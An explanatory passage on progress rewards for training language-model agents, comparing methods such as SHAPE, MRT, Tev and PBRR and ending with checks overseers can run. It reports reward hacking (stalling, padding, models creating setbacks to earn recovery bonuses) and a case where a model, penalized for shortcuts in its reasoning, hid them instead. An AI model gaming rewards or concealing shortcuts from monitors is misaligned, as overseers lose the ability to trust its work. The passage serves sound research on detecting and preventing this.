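This method needs a task with several facts that a computer can check along the way. It helps little if there are only one or two checks, or if they all pass on the last turn. It also counts only checks that fail at the start, so an agent that breaks something that was fine before loses the outcome reward but no progress points.

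### The price of discouraging padding

ProCredit does not penalize needless turns, because it counts later rewards in full. Discounting would seem to fix this, because with a discount factor of 0.95, each extra turn cuts the value that earlier turns get from later rewards by 5 percent.

But discounting also penalizes necessary turns. When several attempts succeeded, the shortest nearly always got the most credit, so the 9-billion-parameter model learned to finish in fewer turns. On the hardest tasks, its average attempt shrank from 31.2 turns to 24.1, and its success rate fell from 19.4 to 9.8 percent. Success on easy tasks fell less, from 95.2 to 88.6 percent.

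*SHAPE* charges for length in a gentler way. It leaves the outcome reward undiscounted and discounts only a math model's estimated chance of success after each step, more heavily when the step is long. Compared with a reward for the plain change in that chance, a step then costs about

(1 − γ) × estimated chance of success

With γ = 0.9, the penalty for a long step is about 0.01 points when the chance of success is 10 percent and 0.08 when it is 80 percent. The model therefore loses little by exploring while it is stuck, but loses more by rambling once it is close to the answer. Three models trained this way used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than models trained on outcomes alone and were about 3 percentage points more accurate. Estimating the chance of success made training about 17 percent more expensive.

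Even this discount can be too strong. When the discount factor could fall to 0.7, the models cut their reasoning short and their performance collapsed. An overseer who wants to discourage padding therefore has to watch accuracy on hard tasks, which take the most steps to solve.

The same experiments also show why rewards for progress must penalize setbacks. An earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), gives each step of a correct solution a bonus that grows with the remaining chance of failure. If we ignore the weight on this bonus, a solution whose chances of success are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at three points earns 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. If a mistake lowers the middle figure to 0.1 and the model then recovers, it earns 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.5. MRT can thus reward a model for recovering from its own mistakes.

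Late in training, MRT's models took bursts of steps that lowered their chance of success, while such steps steadily became rarer under SHAPE. This fits the idea that MRT taught models to create setbacks, but ordinary mistakes would look the same on the graph.

### Why Tev lets failed attempts keep some credit

Under the strict rule of Ng, Harada and Russell, the learner gives back all its progress rewards by the end. Every failed attempt then has the same total again, so a training method that compares totals can't tell them apart. Both ProCredit and Tev therefore let the agent keep its credit for final progress. Tev's total is

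1 point if the attempt passes + 0.25 × final progress

where progress runs from 0 to 1. A passing attempt earns 1.25 points and a failed one at most 0.25, so no amount of partial progress can outrank a success. The agent with the complete but unsubmitted database got 0.25 and would have gained another point by submitting it. It stopped short because it ran out of room, not because stopping paid.

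Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the objective. One success always beats one failure, but a policy that succeeds less often can still have the higher average. Suppose one policy passes 10 percent of the time and usually gets 90 percent of the way when it fails. It averages

0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33

Another policy passes 20 percent of the time, but when it fails, it gets only 10 percent of the way. It averages 0.27, so training would favor the less successful policy. With Tev's weights, this can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

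Ma and colleagues prove that letting the learner keep the reward for its final progress leaves the best policies unchanged if the learner can complete the task every time. If even the best policy sometimes fails, the learner may give up some successes for failures that get further. Giving progress less weight reduces this risk but also weakens the progress reward when successes and failures are mixed.

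### What Tev has to know about each task

Tev requires a detailed answer key. A program first generates the correct final state of a task, such as a complete shop database, and then creates the messy files from which the agent must recover it. Because the program has the correct result for every stage, it can score the agent's work after each turn without a language model judge.

Later stages depend on earlier ones, so an agent that calculates the right sales totals from a wrong table gets no credit for them. Before using a task, the researchers also try 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, and reject the task if any of them earns progress points. They built 1,170 tasks this way. Once the programs exist, scoring takes few resources, but people still have to review the design for each new kind of work.

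The study compared rewards on 18 long computing and math tasks, using a model with 9 billion parameters. Each model attempted each task five times.

| Reward | Average score, from 0 to 1 | Tasks solved at least once | Processor hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Progress held after each turn, plus outcome | 0.29 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
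| Changes in progress, plus outcome | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

The number of solved tasks differed by only one, so this result proves little. The saving in computing time is more convincing. Training discarded any set of attempts that all earned the same reward and collected new ones, which happened more often when rewards depended only on the outcome.

Agents rewarded for the progress they held took longer and more often ran out of room before submitting. Chen and colleagues showed that this kind of reward could favor stalling. But these agents also had a discount factor of 0, while the others had 1, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding old progress.

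### Progress rewards without a ready-made answer key

The strict rule can still speed up learning when the learner is a program that evaluates each state or action, because it can use a reward before giving it back. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the strict rule to train simulated robots. A language model divided each task into parts and wrote a program that scored the robot's progress. On hard tasks such as standing a peg upright, the robots succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, while other methods that used language models stayed below 15 percent. The robots also received a description of the current part of the task, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

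In many tasks, a program can't score the state so easily. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*) had agents judge their own progress while shopping in a simulated online store. Asking two large models to estimate their progress before each action lowered their success rate by 5.2 percentage points on average. Showing them examples that a model had labeled after seeing the outcome raised their success rate by about 3.3 points.

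The researchers then trained smaller models to review each finished attempt and estimate their own progress, and rewarded changes in those estimates. This raised success by up to 11.6 points compared with the same training without reviews. But a learner that scores its own progress could get more reward by inflating its scores. The models saw the real outcome before making their estimates, which should help, but a check on the store itself would be harder to inflate.

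### Making part rewards depend on the outcome

An overseer can withhold rewards for the parts of a task until the whole task succeeds. Wang and colleagues did this by rewarding a good critique only if the model also chose the better answer. The learner then gains nothing by completing some parts and abandoning the rest.

Giving the bonus only after a success removes the reward for stalling, but it doesn't help a learner that has never succeeded. It may also still reward padding. If each tool call earns a bonus after a success, an agent that already has the answer can make ten extra calls before giving it. The overseer should therefore count each part once, or reward only features that make a successful result better.

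*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses partial scores only to rank failures. Each task has a list of requirements, and a failed attempt gets a score based on the share it meets. A successful attempt already meets them all, so adding a partial score would reward the same thing twice.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts. One succeeds, and the other three fail after meeting 20, 50 and 80 percent of the requirements. Training first subtracts the average outcome from each outcome and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the success 1.5 points and each failure −0.5. It then compares the failures' partial scores in the same way and adds half of each result to that failure's points.

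| Attempt | From the outcome | From the part score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Failure, 80% of requirements | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Failure, 50% of requirements | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Failure, 20% of requirements | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Here the near miss is neither encouraged nor discouraged, and the worst failure is discouraged the most. Even if all four attempts had failed, the part scores would still rank them.

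Part scores can do harm even when only failures receive them. Qu and colleagues' extra rewards also counted only for complete failures, yet all three led to fewer successful repairs than the test reward alone. A database command can run without fixing anything, whereas every success must meet each item on a good list of requirements. The Shanghai researchers used a language model to check the list, so their agents could still learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user. They also changed the training tasks and reused a set of 64 near misses, so their results don't show how much restricting part scores to failures contributed.

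### Fading out the reward

Fading lets an overseer use a crude progress reward early and remove it before it does much harm. It helped the video-editing agents and most of Qin and colleagues' tool users, but it can be difficult to time.

Suppose Fido's owner gradually shrinks the biscuits on the path but leaves a prize worth 10 in the house. At γ = 0.99, pacing for full-size biscuits is worth 49.75, so going inside becomes the better choice only once the biscuits are about a fifth their original size. Until then, pacing becomes less rewarding but is still the better choice. A dog that has paced all this time may also never have found the prize.

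Fading the reward as the learner becomes more successful doesn't help if the learner never succeeds. If the owner reduces the biscuits only after Fido goes inside, Fido can keep pacing and get full biscuits forever.

A fixed schedule avoids this problem but may remove the progress reward before a slow learner can do without it. A sensible compromise is to start fading the reward after a set number of attempts, or sooner if the success rate rises. If the success rate then falls, the overseer can bring back a progress reward, this time one that penalizes lost progress.

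### Repairing a reward by comparing behavior

Sometimes an overseer can see that a learner is behaving badly without knowing how to correct the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It starts with the overseer's faulty reward and learns a correction for each step:

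repaired reward = original reward + correction

The method trains a policy on the current reward. A person then compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, which might come from simple rules or a few demonstrations, and chooses the better ones. The method adjusts the reward correction to fit these choices and repeats the process with a new policy.

The program is designed to leave the rewards for two attempts unchanged if the original reward ranked them correctly. If the ranking was wrong, the program favors lowering the worse attempt's reward over raising the better one's.

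Fido's owner could compare a long bout of pacing with a direct walk into the house. Pacing earns more biscuits under the original scheme, but she prefers the direct walk. Both include steps toward the house, but only pacing includes steps back, so the program would tend to apply its correction to the steps back and learn the penalty an engineer would have calculated. It might need more comparisons to learn that going back through the flowerbeds is just as bad.

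Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues analyze a version of this method in which the program sometimes compares other policies that could still turn out to be best. They prove that if the true return is a weighted sum of known features, the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

The other result covers the simpler version that always uses the reference policy. With unlimited data, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference. This assumes that people judge each attempt by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones, and that they never make mistakes. If the reference policy is poor, the resulting policy may also be poor.

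The researchers tested the simpler version on four problems designed to produce reward hacking. In one, cars rewarded for a high average speed block a highway entrance so that other cars can't join and slow them down. In another, a program that should water tomatoes visits a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered. The other two involve pandemic lockdowns and insulin doses.

Within the allowed number of comparisons, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four problems and produced better policies than the reference policies. After two corrections, it was well ahead on every problem except traffic. It also did at least as well as the alternatives when the reference policy was random. Removing the two rules about what to correct made training less stable and worsened the results.

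These are good results for a repair method, but the comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward and occasionally made errors. Neither proof covers this setup exactly. Real people might be fooled by tomatoes that only look watered. On the insulin problem, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so a repair can stop working as the learner finds new mistakes in it.

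### Penalizing what the overseer can see

Penalizing whatever made unwanted behavior noticeable can make the behavior harder to notice. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

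An overseer who counted only the open discussions would have thought the penalty worked much better than it did. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

When Cheng and colleagues penalized repeated text, their model repeated itself in different words. Likewise, if an agent rewarded for progress loses points for writing "I will run the test again," it may stop writing the sentence but keep running the test. A penalty for losing progress is safer because the agent can avoid it only by keeping its progress, provided that the overseer measures progress correctly.

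### Three checks an overseer can run

**Overseers can plot progress reward against completion.** If the learner earns more progress reward while completing fewer tasks, as the video-editing agents did, something is wrong. If progress reward rises while completion stays at zero, the learner may be looping or approaching its first success. The overseer can tell which by also plotting the furthest point the learner reaches. Fido may earn 50 biscuits by pacing without getting past position 4, while a dog that is learning the route gets further from day to day.

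When the reward penalizes lost progress, the overseer should plot gains and losses separately, because they cancel out in the total. It also helps to plot failed attempts on their own. Progress in these attempts should rise as the learner improves, but if more and more of them end just short of completion, the learner may be stalling.

**Overseers can count revisited states and repeated actions.** In the Shanghai laboratory's search training, a program checks whether the agent is repeating recent queries or returning to recent web pages. SHAPE counts the steps after which success becomes less likely. To detect stalling, the overseer can count attempts in which the agent had everything it needed but never submitted the result, such as the finished database.

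An agent that reruns a test after changing its code learns something new, so the overseer should count a repeat as a problem only when nothing relevant has changed. The Shanghai researchers subtract points for repeated searches, up to a limit. An agent can avoid this penalty by rewording its searches, so the overseer also needs a separate way to detect repetition.

Padding is harder to count because each useless step may be different. To detect it, the overseer can remove some steps from a successful attempt and run the rest again. If the shortened attempt still succeeds, the agent didn't need those steps to reach the result, though they may have been a sensible precaution.

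**One remedy is to retrain without the progress reward.** The overseer should give both groups the same starting model, tasks and computing time, then compare how often the learners finish, not how much reward they earn. In Tev's comparison, one update with outcome rewards took nearly twice as many processor hours as one with progress rewards, so comparing equal numbers of updates would have hidden much of the benefit of progress rewards. Each group needs several runs because results under the same reward can differ by several percentage points.

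If learners trained without progress rewards finish the task more often than those trained with them, the progress reward is doing harm. If neither group ever finishes, the overseer can't tell whether the reward is bad or the task is too hard. The overseer can then train a third group using the same measure of progress, but reward changes in it, so that learners lose reward when they lose ground. If this group finishes, the task was achievable and the original reward was the problem.
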